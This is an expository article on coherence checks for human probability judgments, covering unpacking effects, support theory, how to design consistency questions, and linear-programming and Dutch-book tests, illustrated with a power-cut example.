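# Coherence checks and the reconciliation of incoherent probability judgments

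## How wording changes probability judgments, and what coherence requires

A probability judgment is a person's own numerical estimate of how likely something is. People rely on such judgments when there is no long record of similar cases, as when a doctor sees an unusual patient or an analyst has to estimate the chance of a war. These judgments often contradict each other. Someone may give an event a probability of 20% and then give the separate ways it could happen probabilities that add up to 30%. A coherence check finds such contradictions by comparing a person's answers with the rules of probability. In reconciliation, the person or a calculation then replaces the contradictory answers with a set that obeys the rules. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compared this task with a surveyor's. A surveyor's measurements of angle and distance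 generally disagree with plane geometry because every measurement has some error, and he uses the geometry to get better estimates from them.

### The rules that judgments can break

Four rules do nearly all the work.

- An event and its complement, which is the event that it does not happen, have probabilities that sum to one. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3, the chance of no rain is 0.7.
- If an event can happen in several ways that exclude each other, and the list of ways is complete, the probabilities of the parts sum to the probability of the whole. "Warm and rainy" plus "cold and rainy" must equal "rainy".
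- A narrower event is no likelier than a broader one that contains it. Every warm and rainy day is a rainy day, so "warm and rainy" cannot have the higher probability.
- The probability that two things both happen equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The last rule is the easiest to break without noticing. Lindley and his co-authors imagine a meteorologist who assigns a probability of 0.4 to rain on the first day, 0.8 to rain on the second day if the first is wet, and 0.2 to rain on both days. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but the first two require the third to be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

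A partition is a list of outcomes of which exactly one will occur. A special case of the second rule is that the probabilities across a partition sum to one, because one of the outcomes is certain to occur.

A set of probability judgments is coherent if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. A distribution assigns each possible outcome a non-negative probability, and these probabilities sum to one. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines the numbers q₁, …, qₙ for the events E₁, …, Eₙ as coherent when a single probability measure P gives P(Eᵢ) = qᵢ for every event. Checking judgments in pairs can miss incoherence. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to a warm day, 0.6 to a rainy day and 0.2 to a day that is both. Any two of these judgments are coherent together, but all three imply that the probability of "warm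 or rainy" is 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1, which exceeds one. The set is therefore incoherent, even if the forecaster never judged the probability of "warm or rainy".

### Packed and unpacked descriptions

People break these simple rules partly through carelessness and poor arithmetic, but a good deal of the incoherence comes from the wording of the question. A packed description names an event as a whole, such as "death due to an accident." An unpacked description lists the ways the event could happen, such as "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident." These two phrases cover exactly the same deaths, so they must have the same probability, but people tend to give the second one more.

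*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) gave an early demonstration that people largely overlook possibilities a description leaves out. Experienced mechanics saw a tree diagram of the reasons a car fails to start and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged on each branch. Some saw the full tree of seven main branches, and others saw it with three branches removed. The second group should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" to include every fault on the missing branches, but they raised it by much too little.

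The same effect appears in medical judgments. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with twelve hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them, chosen at random, estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy, and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list, with appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease added before "none of the above". All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition and that their figures should add to 100%. On the short list, "none of the above" averaged 50%. On the long list, the same possibilities (the three added diagnoses plus "none of the above") averaged 69% in total. Because the total was fixed, this increase had to lower the other estimates, and gastroenteritis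 fell from 31% to 16%.

In that patient's case, the long list may simply have reminded doctors of diseases they had forgotten. Forgetting is unlikely to explain a second experiment, because physicians know that a patient may live for another five years. The researchers described a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University, and each physician judged one of four prognoses, which together form a partition. The averages were 14% for dying during the admission, 26% for surviving it but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. They add up to 164%. Redelmeier and his colleagues attributed this result to attention, since each question draws attention to one period of the future and leaves the rest vague. All four averages were also above the frequencies in the medical literature, so the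 judgments were inaccurate as well as jointly impossible.

The excess over 100% seems to arise only when the alternative to the outcome being judged is a vague remainder containing several possibilities. The researchers gave the heart attack case to 149 medical students, half of whom judged the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay and half the chance that he would die there. "Die" is about as specific as "survive", and the average judgments, 78% and 21%, added up to 99%. The total should have exceeded 100% if people simply overrated whatever a question asked about. Asking about a diagnosis may also work as a hint, since a doctor might assume that nobody would ask about a hopeless one. The researchers concede that this may contribute, but point out that the Tel Aviv physicians knew that colleagues were judging other prognoses.

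The effect also extended to decisions. Medical students read the same case of a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache, but the closing sentence differed. It listed either sinusitis alone as a possible cause or sinusitis and four more alarming causes. Of the students who read the short list, 20% would have ordered a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one.

The Stanford doctors were told to make their figures add to 100%. Any doctor who did so gave coherent answers, whether on the short list or the long one. The wording still affected those answers, but a check on one person's sums would not have detected this. In the Tel Aviv experiment, too, the contradiction is between groups, since no physician judged more than one prognosis. Showing that individuals contradict themselves requires the same person's answers to all the parts.

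### Support theory

The hospital experiments were a test of support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had set out the year before in *Support Theory* (1994). Their central move was to attach judged probabilities to descriptions of events, which they call hypotheses, where earlier models had attached them to the events themselves. Each description evokes a certain amount of support, written s, in the mind of the judge. Support is the strength of the evidence in favour of the description as the judge sees it, and it may come from data or from an impression, for instance how closely a student named Jim resembles the stereotype of an engineer. The judged probability that A holds rather than B, when exactly one of them does, is then

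P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A evokes three units of support and B evokes one, the judge gives A a probability of 0.75 and, when asked about B instead, gives B 0.25. Under the formula, the two answers to a two-way question always sum to one, which fits the 99% in the survival question.

The second assumption concerns unpacking a description into its parts. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) illustrates it with homicide. The support for "homicide" is at most the support for "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger", which is at most the sum of the support for each kind when the judge evaluates them separately. Combined with the formula, this means that unpacking a description tends to raise its judged probability, and unpacking its rival tends to lower it. The resulting pattern, in which the whole is judged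 less probable than the sum of its parts, is called subadditivity.

An example with invented numbers shows how the totals can exceed one. Suppose a student has one of four majors, and the evidence gives each major one unit of support. Someone judging the probability of economics compares its support with that of "not economics". If he considered the other three majors separately, "not economics" would have three units, economics would get 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, and the four majors would total one. But he considers "not economics" as a single category. Suppose this gives it only half as much support, or 1.5 units. Economics then gets 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.40. If he judges each of the other majors the same way, the total is 1.60.

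Koehler and his co-authors ran such an experiment. They told 115 students and staff at Stanford that certain college students each majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and named one course that each had taken. The participants judged all sixteen combinations of course and major, with the questions in mixed order and a different student's name on each, so that nothing prompted them to make four answers sum to 100%. The instructions did remind them that a 35% chance of one major means a 65% chance of some other. Only 7 of the 115 had totals of 100% or less. The experiment provides the evidence about individuals that the hospital studies lack, but it kept related questions apart, and people who see them side by side have a better chance of noticing that their answers total more than 100%.

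In the same experiment, the judged probabilities had higher totals for courses that suit almost any social scientist, such as statistics or Western civilisation, than for courses that suit hardly any, such as French literature or modern physics. Koehler and his colleagues explain this by supposing that judges discount the lumped alternatives more steeply when the possibility they are judging looks stronger, so that a judge with a good case for psychology thinks less carefully about the alternatives. In the invented example, if the lump counts at 75% of its contents when each major has one unit of support, and at 50% when each has two, the judged probabilities rise from 0.31 to 0.40 and the total from 1.23 to 1.60, although the evidence does not favour any major over another. Koehler and his colleagues also found that more incriminating detail about every suspect in a crime story raised the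 total, so extra information can make a judge less coherent.

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, list nine papers, published between 1974 and 1999, that report totals above one among both laypeople and experts, including options traders. They also note that judgments comparing two specific possibilities typically sum to one, but cite later work that complicates this. *Support Theory* reports that the excess is smaller when people judge frequencies (how many out of 100?) than when they judge probabilities. Totals can also fall below one. In an example from the 1978 paper, one of the three authors had estimated how another of them would die. He gave 0.33 to heart failure, 0.27 to cancer, 0.23 to any other disease and 0.12 to an unnatural cause, which comes to 0.95. He also gave heart failure 0.41 on the assumption that the death was natural. Since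 his figure for an unnatural cause leaves 0.88 for a natural one, the multiplication rule gives heart failure 0.36, not the 0.33 he had written. One man's figures prove little about a theory, but they do suggest that professional knowledge of probability does not prevent incoherence.

### A power cut in winter

The conflicts are easiest to follow in a small numerical example. A judge considers whether a town will have a power cut lasting more than a day this winter, and gives five probabilities.

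| Event | Judge's probability |
|---|---|
| A power cut of more than a day | 0.20 |
| A first such cut caused by a storm | 0.12 |
| A first such cut caused by equipment failure | 0.10 |
| A first such cut caused by anything else | 0.08 |
| No such cut | 0.85 |

The word "first" makes the three causes mutually exclusive, because only one cut can be the first. Without it, the probabilities of "a cut caused by a storm" and "a cut caused by equipment failure" could properly add up to more than the probability of a cut, since a bad winter could bring two long cuts, one from a storm and one from a failed transformer. "Anything else" makes the list of causes complete.

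The three causes sum to 0.30, but the judge gave the cut as a whole 0.20. This breaks the rule about parts and wholes by 0.10, in the direction support theory predicts. The cut and its complement sum to 1.05, which breaks the complement rule by 0.05, although people usually do well on two-way questions like this one. The three causes and "no such cut" partition the winter into four outcomes, whose probabilities total 1.15. The excess of 0.15 is the sum of the other two errors.

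A fourth conflict is less obvious. The judgments break the rule about narrower and broader events, because "storm or equipment failure" gets 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22, which is more than the 0.20 for a cut from any cause. No single cause is judged likelier than a cut, so the violation appears only when causes are combined. The multiplication rule is untested, because the judge has given no probability that assumes something else has happened.

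The judge has in effect given three different probabilities for a cut. He gave 0.20 directly, his probabilities for the causes imply 0.30, and his 0.85 for no cut implies 0.15.

### Coherence and accuracy

At most one of those three can be right, and possibly none is. If the judge's numbers were all correct, then out of a hundred winters like this one, 20 would have a long cut and 85 would not, which makes 105. The true proportions must obey the rules of probability because they come from counting. A set of numbers that breaks the rules therefore contains at least one error, and we can know this in October, before any storm has come.

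Coherent judgments can still be badly wrong. A neighbour might give a probability of 0.02 to a power cut, 0.01 to one caused by a storm, 0.005 to one from each of the other two causes, and 0.98 to no cut. These probabilities add up correctly. But if the town loses power for two days every other winter, the neighbour's estimate for a cut is far too low, and the first judge's incoherent estimates are much closer.

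Lindley and his co-authors distinguish coherence from two other tests of a probability judgment. The first compares the judgment with a known value, such as the probability of a royal flush in poker or the accident rate on a stretch of road, but most events that people argue about have no such value. The second is calibration, which requires, for example, that it rain on about two-thirds of the days to which a meteorologist gives a two-thirds chance of rain. Testing calibration takes a long run of forecasts and their outcomes. Coherence can be checked with only several related judgments from the same person, without known values or outcomes, which is much of its appeal for events that happen once or have never happened.

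The two ideas are more firmly linked than the example of the hundred winters suggests. Hess and Levine restate a theorem by Predd and colleagues about proper scoring rules, which are penalties for probability forecasts that are lowest in expectation when the forecaster states what he believes. For any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that receives a lower penalty no matter which events occur. So some coherent set of forecasts would have given the first judge a lower penalty than his own, whatever the winter brings. That set would not necessarily beat the forecasts of someone who knows the state of the town's transformers.

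Calculation can measure and remove the conflicts among the judge's five probabilities, but we cannot determine the source of the error from those numbers alone. He may have thought carefully about the town's record of long cuts when he said 0.20, then inflated the probability of each cause because the question named it. Or he may have thought only of storms until the question mentioned old equipment, in which case the 0.30 reflects more knowledge than the 0.20.

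## Choosing the extra questions

The conflicts in the power-cut example showed up only because the judge answered five questions. If he had given just his 0.20 for a long cut, no check could have found him incoherent, since any single number between 0 and 1 is consistent with some probability distribution. A check needs at least two answers that a rule of probability connects. An analyst who cares about one probability therefore has to ask about something else too, and her choice of extra questions determines which conflicts she can find.

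| Extra question | Wording for the power cut | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| The complement | How likely is a winter with no long cut? | This and the probability of a long cut sum to one |
| The full list of parts | How likely is a first long cut caused by a storm? By equipment failure? By anything else? | The causes sum to the whole |
| A second partition of the same event | How likely is a first long cut in December? In January? In February? | The months sum to the same whole as the causes |
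| The joint event beside its conditional steps | How likely is a severe storm? A long cut, if there is a severe storm? Both? | The storm's probability times the conditional one equals the joint one |
| A ratio | How many times likelier is a storm than equipment failure as the cause of the first long cut? | The ratio equals one probability divided by the other |

### What the complement question misses

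Asking for the probability of the complement takes the least effort of any check, because it adds only one question. It catches slips, such as overlooking a "not" or typing 0.8 for 0.08. It is close to useless against distortions caused by wording, as the support formula shows.

The formula gives A, judged against B, a probability of s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). If the analyst reverses the question, B gets s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)), so the two answers sum to one whatever the values of s(A) and s(B). A wording that inflates s(A) raises the first answer and lowers the second by the same amount.

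Suppose a judge follows the formula exactly. If "a long power cut" evokes one unit of support and "no long power cut" evokes four, he answers 0.20 and 0.80. If the analyst had instead asked about "a long power cut caused by a storm, by equipment failure or by anything else", the longer description might have evoked 1.5 units, and he would have answered 1.5/5.5 = 0.27 and 0.73. Both pairs pass the complement check, but the two descriptions cover the same event, so at least one pair is wrong.

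Now the analyst asks him about the causes one at a time. A storm evokes 0.6 units, equipment failure 0.5 and anything else 0.4. For each cause, he lumps the quiet winter and the other two causes together as the alternative, and these alternatives evoke 4.4, 4.5 and 4.6 units. He answers 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08. If she also asks for the complements, he gives 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, so every pair sums to one. Yet his probabilities for the causes total 0.30, while he gave 0.20 for the whole. Complement questions cannot reveal this discrepancy, so she has to question him at two levels of detail to detect an unpacking distortion.

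Some evidence suggests that wording does affect answers about the complement. *Support Theory* deals with unpacking, but a question's wording can also suggest how many possibilities there are without listing them. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (2025), a replication of earlier work by Fox and Rottenstreich, asked about 600 people how likely it was that something would *not* happen. One wording of a weather question suggested two possibilities, so someone with no information would answer 50%. Another suggested seven, so the uninformed answer would be 86%. The average answers were 66% and 71%. The averages did not reliably differ on a sports question and a business question, so the effect is modest. But if a wording raises the answer for "it will not happen" by five points and lowers the answer for "it will happen" by about as much, their total stays at about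 100%.

Windschitl (2000), in *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity*, argues that people pass the two-way check so easily largely because they answer on a numerical scale. Someone answering in percentages sees 100 points to divide between two possibilities and knows that 30 for one leaves 70 for the other, so a total of 100 may reveal little about how sure that person feels.

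Windschitl tested this on 440 students at Iowa State University. They read four short stories, each with a set of outcomes of which exactly one would occur. Some read versions in which the evidence favoured every outcome, and others read versions in which it favoured none. Among students who answered in percentages, the average total was between 99 and 105 for the two stories with two outcomes, between 115 and 126 for a story with three, and 132 for one with four. The stories differed in more than the number of outcomes, but the jump is what we would expect from the derivation above. Individual totals for the two-outcome stories had standard deviations of 11 to 17 points, so an error of a few points in one person's total means very little.

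The students who chose phrases behaved differently. One story had two candidates for a political award. Windschitl scored the phrases from 0 to 10 and added the two candidates' scores. The total averaged 10.3 when neither candidate looked suitable and 12.4 when both did. The totals would have matched if more confidence in one candidate had always meant equally less in the other. In a second experiment, students who first gave numerical probabilities later made choices more in line with the two-way rule. Asking for numbers seems to change how people weigh the two sides, which is a reason to ask for the complement after the answers that matter more.

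A judge who knows nothing about the questions can satisfy the complement rule by answering 0.5 every time, because his probabilities for an event and its complement then sum to one. On this check he looks as coherent as an expert. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) calls the resulting cluster of 0.5 answers the "fifty–fifty blip". The analyst can detect such a judge by asking for the probabilities of two mutually exclusive events and of their union. If he answers 0.5 to all three, he is incoherent, because the union should get 1. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) report in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that the 2013 researchers got more accurate results when they left the complement rule out of their measure of coherence.

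### Complements that do not sum to one

Contrary to support theory, the probabilities people give to the two answers to a two-way question don't always total one. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz documented totals below one in 1999. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues reported experiments with totals both above and below one, and proposed an extension of the theory to allow for them.

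An experiment by McKenzie (1998), which Windschitl describes, suggests when this happens. People learned the symptoms of two fictitious diseases, zimosis and puneria. Some learned which disease each symptom pointed to. Others learned about each disease separately, that is, whether or not a symptom was a sign of it. Everyone then saw descriptions of patients who had exactly one of the two diseases, judged the probability of one disease, and later judged the probability of the other. Those who had learned to tell the diseases apart gave answers that largely summed to one. Those who had learned them separately tended to give answers that summed to more than one when the symptoms fitted both diseases and to less than one when they fitted neither.

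People can reach the same result through the inverse fallacy, where they are asked for the probability of a disease given a symptom but answer with the probability of the symptom given the disease. Suppose 70% of patients with one disease and 60% of patients with the other have a fever. Someone making this mistake would give a feverish patient probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 for the two diseases, which total 1.3. If the figures were 20% and 10%, the total would be 0.3. According to *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, the inverse fallacy has accounted for failures of the two-way rule. The paper also calculates an average total of 0.916 from an earlier experiment by Villejoubert and Mandel in which the same people judged both probabilities.

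The same paper remarks that most studies of complements have found "subadditivity", and it uses the word for the 0.916 total, which is below one. In support theory, the word would describe a total above one. Comparisons of these studies should therefore use the totals and ignore the label.

It is still unclear how often people violate the two-way rule for complements. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (2026) describes these violations as particularly surprising and notes that researchers have yet to establish how robust they are across types of experiment. An analyst can therefore take a large failure seriously, as a sign of a slip, an inverse fallacy, or a judge who never compared the two sides. She learns much less from a pass, because most people can get the second answer by subtracting the first from 100.

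### Parts, joint events and ratios

It is natural to pair the main question with questions about the full list of parts, which reveal the unpacking distortion that the complement misses. This check still misses two kinds of error. The judge may underrate "anything else", as the mechanics with the pruned fault tree did, while overrating the causes that the analyst names. If he gives 0.20 for the whole, then answers of 0.09 for a storm, 0.08 for equipment failure and 0.03 for anything else add up correctly and hide both mistakes. He may also make the same error on the whole and the parts. If neither brings to mind that the town's only transformer is forty years old, all of his answers will be too low together.

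The size of the gap also depends on how finely the analyst divides the event, since longer lists tend to produce larger totals. A gap of 0.10 is therefore hard to interpret by itself, and a second partition helps. Suppose the judge's probabilities for three causes sum to 0.30 and those for the three winter months sum to 0.21, against a direct answer of 0.20. Listing the months does not remind him of forgotten possibilities, but listing the causes may, so the 0.30 perhaps reflects something he overlooked when he said 0.20. If the months also sum to 0.30, forgetting is a poor explanation, and he more likely overrates whatever he is asked about. Neither pattern is proof, but a single partition cannot separate the two explanations. It helps to give both partitions the same number of parts, as here, so that a difference in their totals does not come from the length of the list.

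Asking about the joint event needs more care, because without a conditional question a wide range of answers is coherent. Suppose the judge gives 0.50 to a severe storm this winter and 0.20 to a long cut. His probability for both can then be anything from 0 to 0.20. An answer of 0.25 fails, since a storm with a cut cannot be more likely than a cut, but 0.02 and 0.19 both pass. People gave a joint event too high a probability in the same way in the Linda problem, where they rated her more likely to be a feminist and a bank teller than to be a bank teller. If the judge adds that a long cut has a probability of 0.30 *given* a severe storm, the joint probability has to be 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15, so 0.02 and 0.19 now fail. A further question, about a long cut in a winter without a severe storm, checks his overall probability for a long cut. If he answers 0.20, his answers imply an overall probability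 of 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.25, but he originally gave 0.20.

People often break even the loose version of this rule. In *The Probabilities of Unique Events* (2012), 39 participants estimated the probability of one event, of another, and of both. On 56% of trials, no probability distribution was consistent with the three estimates. Every participant gave at least one such set, and 27 did so on at least half of their trials. The participants as a group still did better than chance, since three numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 break the rule 83% of the time. A joint question cannot reveal the error of a judge who overestimates the probability of every step and then multiplies correctly, because those answers obey the rule.

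Ratios, by contrast, may leave nothing to check. When the judge who follows the support formula compares the other outcomes with "anything else" as the cause of the first long cut, he says that a storm is 1.5 times as likely, equipment failure 1.25 times, and a winter with no long cut 10 times. The four outcomes are then in the proportions 1.5, 1.25, 1 and 10, and dividing each by their total, 13.75, gives probabilities of 0.11, 0.09, 0.07 and 0.73. These would sum to one whatever ratios he gave. They also give a long cut a probability of 0.27, while his direct answer was 0.20, so the ratio format has removed the incoherence but kept the effect of unpacking.

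To check ratios, an analyst has to ask for more of them than she needs. If a storm is 1.2 times as likely as equipment failure, and equipment failure is 1.25 times as likely as all other causes combined, then a storm must be 1.5 times as likely as all other causes combined, and a judge who says "twice" has contradicted himself. Ratios among the causes don't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low overall, because someone who overestimates all three by 50% gives the same ratios as someone who estimates them correctly.

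Earlier work had found an advantage in deriving probabilities from ratio judgments. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) tested the accuracy of direct and ratio judgments about future events and events with known distributions. Replacing the answers with coherent ones by calculation always improved accuracy. The benefit of giving more coherent judges more weight in an average varied with the format and the weighting method. Judges were overconfident to a comparable degree in both formats, so ratio judgments do not seem to reduce overconfidence, and the case for them has to depend on how easily people can answer ratio questions.

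### How many questions, and about what

The burden on the judge can be small. In *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, Olson and Karvetski (2013) collected sets of probabilities in which only one was of real interest and the others served to measure coherence. Two additional judgments were enough for a significant gain in accuracy over a simple average of the judges. The gain came from both adjusting each judge's answers to make them coherent and giving more weight to judges who needed less adjustment, so it does not show that asking two more questions improves anyone's thinking. Two is also the smallest number of extra questions that allows the check on rival possibilities (one event, its rival, and either of them), and answering them takes about as much effort as giving a lower and an upper bound.

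The extra questions should be about the event of interest. Fan and colleagues found that coherence predicted accuracy better on the items used to measure it than on unrelated items. Collins and colleagues found the same in data from 58 students who each answered related questions on 60 topics. A student's coherence on a topic predicted the accuracy of their answer on that topic much better than their average coherence on the other 59 did. A short test of someone's probability skills at the start of a session is therefore a weak substitute for a coherence check on the question of interest.

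### Order, spacing and independence

When a judge answers related questions side by side, he can make the answers agree by arithmetic. If he can still see that he gave the long cut a probability of 0.20, he needs only to choose probabilities for its three causes that add up to 0.20. The last of the four numbers then follows from the other three, so it doesn't give the analyst a separate judgment.

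If his direct answer and the total of his separate answers each have a typical error of 0.06, and the two errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 0.06/√2, or about 0.04. If he has fitted the parts to the whole, the two answers are the same number, so averaging them leaves the error at 0.06. In practice the errors are never fully independent, because one person's ignorance affects all his answers, but adjusting the parts by arithmetic removes whatever independence there was.

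The order of the questions also has this kind of effect. In the 2012 experiment with 39 participants, people gave incoherent answers on 62% of trials when they estimated the joint event first and on 51% when they estimated it last. They also took longer to estimate it when it came first, about 12.8 seconds against 7.6. Those who had already judged the separate events presumably had numbers to work from. An analyst who wants the judge's unaided view of a whole should ask for it before asking about its parts.

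The best evidence on spacing comes from the 58 students, whose answers Collins and colleagues reanalysed. On each topic the students judged four statements, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one or the other. In one experiment, 30 students judged one statement from every topic before returning to any topic, while in the other, 28 students judged all the statements on a topic consecutively. The researchers then drew random groups of students a thousand times and counted how often an average that gave more weight to coherent judges beat a plain one. For groups of two, it did so in more than 82% of draws when the statements were far apart and in more than 59% when they were consecutive. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the draws for each experiment came from the same 30 or 28 people,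 and different students took part in the two experiments.

Collins and colleagues' explanation is persuasive, though. A student who knows the answer gives 1 to Armstrong, 0 to Aldrin and 1 to either, however many questions come between. A student who is guessing may say 0.6 for Armstrong and, much later, 0.5 for Aldrin and 0.8 for either. If the questions are next to each other, he notices the sum and corrects it, and his answers become as coherent as those of the student who knows. Spacing doesn't help to detect a student who is certain that it was Aldrin, because his answers of 0, 1 and 1 are perfectly coherent.

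Sometimes the opposite arrangement is better. Collins and colleagues also reanalysed experiments in which 2,858 people received statistics about two species of turtle and had to work out further probabilities from them. People could reach the right answer by applying the rules of probability, and the researchers recommend making the relations between questions as plain as possible for tasks like this. They think forecasting requires both knowing the facts and combining them properly. For forecasts, it seems sensible to start by separating the questions and hiding earlier answers, record what the judge says, and only then show him everything together. The reverse order would not work, because he could not forget that the probabilities of his causes had to sum to 0.20.

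The software can make a check useless by filling in one of the answers. In the turtle experiments, when a participant set the slider for one species to 20%, the slider for the other moved to 80%. This saves participants some effort, but the second probability then adds no information.

### Different judges, and judges who decline

If different people judge the whole and each of the parts, no one can make the answers agree by adding them up. The hospital experiments exposed the effect of wording this way. However, a gap between groups may reflect differences between the people in them. Suppose that four random groups of 25 each judge one item, either the long cut or one of its three causes, and that answers within a group have a standard deviation of 0.20. Each group's average then has a standard error of 0.20/√25 = 0.04, and the gap between the whole and the sum of the causes has a standard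 error of 0.08, so a gap of 0.10 could easily be chance. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the gap falls to 0.04, and a gap of 0.10 is less likely to be chance. Even then, the analyst can't ask any individual judge to reconsider an incoherent set of answers, because each has judged only one item. With a panel of eight experts, she therefore has little choice but to ask each of them all the questions and rely on spacing the questions apart.

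Judges should also be able to skip a question. Collins and colleagues cite a study by Bennett and others (2018) in which letting people choose whether to answer improved the group's accuracy. Skipping also reduces the number of 0.5 answers that mean "I have no idea". In the turtle experiments, four people answered 0.5 to everything. Their answers were coherent even under the rules for conditional probabilities, so a harder check would not have filtered them out. But if a judge gives a probability for the whole and skips one of the causes, the analyst has nothing to compare, or can check only that the remaining causes do not exceed the whole. She can reduce this problem by letting people skip a whole topic but not single questions within it. She might also record a skipped topic separately from an answer of 0.5, because some judges who say 0.5 have thought about it and mean it.

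## Testing a set of answers and measuring the gap

With five answers about a power cut, the analyst can find the conflicts by addition because she knows which sums to check. With fifteen answers, some of them conditional, she could easily miss a conflict. The answers are coherent if a single probability distribution agrees with all of them, so she can test every rule at once by looking for such a distribution.

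### Listing the possible worlds

Lindley and colleagues imagine a meteorologist who gives a probability of 0.4 that the first day will be wet, 0.8 that the second will be wet if the first is, and 0.2 that both will be. To test these answers, the analyst first lists the possible worlds, meaning every combination of the events that could occur. The four here are rain on both days, on the first only, on the second only, and on neither. She then tries to give each world a weight so that no weight is negative, the weights sum to one, and they reproduce all of his answers.

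His third answer sets the weight of "both days" at 0.2. His first requires the two worlds with a wet first day to total 0.4, so "first day only" must also get 0.2. Rain would then follow a wet first day half the time, but he said 0.8, which would require "both days" to have a weight of 0.32. No weights satisfy all three answers, so they are incoherent.

Every condition in this search is a linear equation or inequality in the weights. Even the conditional answer is linear, because it requires the weight of "both days" to be 0.8 times the combined weight of the two worlds with a wet first day. The search is therefore a linear programme, which spreadsheet software can solve. Nau (1981) worked out this use of linear programming in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* and remarked that earlier writers did not seem to have treated it explicitly.

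The weights can't be negative, even if they satisfy the sums. One of Nau's examples has three possible outcomes, and someone gives two of them a probability of 0.6 each. Weights of 0.6, 0.6 and −0.2 would match both answers and sum to one, but a probability can't be negative, so the answers are incoherent.

The analyst can also use the programme to find out which answers to a further question would be coherent, by finding the weights that make an event most and least likely. If the meteorologist had given only his first two answers, his probability for rain on the second day could be anything from 0.32 to 0.92. If someone gives two events 0.6 each, the probability that both occur has to lie between 0.2 and 0.6, so *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors* classes both 0.1 and 0.7 as incoherent. The analyst can calculate this range during the interview and skip a question if every answer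 to it would be coherent.

### Bets that lose in every world

A probability can also serve as a price. If the meteorologist gives rain on the first day 0.4, he should regard 40p as fair for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and be willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. For a conditional probability, the seller refunds the price if the condition fails. An opponent who knows nothing about the weather can then offer him three bets at his own prices:

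- He pays 80p for a ticket that pays £1 if the second day is wet, with a refund if the first day is dry.
- He pays 32p for a ticket that pays 80p if the first day is wet.
- He receives 20p for a ticket on which he must pay out £1 if both days are wet.

| Weather | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | His total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both days wet | +20p | +48p | −80p | −12p |
| Only the first day wet | −80p | +48p | +20p | −12p |
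| First day dry | 0 | −32p | +20p | −12p |

Whatever the weather, he loses 12p, which is the difference between the 0.32 that his first two answers imply and the 0.20 he gave. Economists and philosophers call this a sure loss, and the set of bets a Dutch book.

Every linear programme has a companion problem, its dual. Nau showed that the dual of the search for weights is a search for bets with a sure loss, and that exactly one of the two searches succeeds. This generalises a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. The analyst can therefore always show the judge either a distribution that agrees with all his answers or a list of bets, each fair by his own figures, that together are certain to lose him money.

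Few people would accept the three bets if they saw them side by side, but the argument doesn't require anyone to bet. The sure loss measures the conflict in easily understood units. A judge who refuses the third bet because he sees that the three together guarantee a loss has also seen that 0.20 does not fit his other answers.

Answers can pass this test and still be questionable. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.20 to a long power cut, made up of 0.12 for one caused by a storm, 0.08 for one caused by equipment failure, and 0 for one with any other cause. These answers are coherent, but he would have to give away a ticket on "any other cause", and its owner could win but not lose. Nau distinguishes coherence from strict coherence, which rules out such tickets by requiring a positive probability for every possible outcome. He thinks the stricter standard is closer to how people ordinarily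 behave when the number of outcomes is finite.

The main practical difficulty is the number of worlds. Three events that can occur in any combination give 8 worlds, ten give 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) describes the test as a table with one row for each answer and one column for each world, a form it credits to Nilsson (1986). It explains that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Software often avoids writing out the whole table. A coherent set of k answers always has a distribution that uses at most k + 1 worlds, so the program can begin with a few worlds and add others only when they help. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) sets out this method, called column generation. An analyst with one judge and ten events will not need it. Logical relations between the events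 also reduce the number of worlds, and the five answers about the power cut involve only four.

### Measuring how large the conflict is

The simplest measure is the raw gap in a sum. The power-cut judge's five answers leave three such gaps, which the table below lists with the other measures. Raw gaps are easy to explain to him, but they overlap.

The judge is certain to lose 15p if an opponent sells him a £1 ticket on each of the four outcomes, because he pays £1.15 and exactly one ticket pays out. These bets don't use his 0.20 for the cut as a whole, but two smaller sets of bets do. If he sells a ticket on the cut for 20p and buys tickets on the causes for 30p, he loses 10p. If he buys tickets on "a cut" and "no cut" for £1.05, he loses 5p. When the opponent combines the two sets, the judge sells and buys the same ticket on the cut at the same price, so those trades cancel and leave the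 four tickets and the 15p loss.

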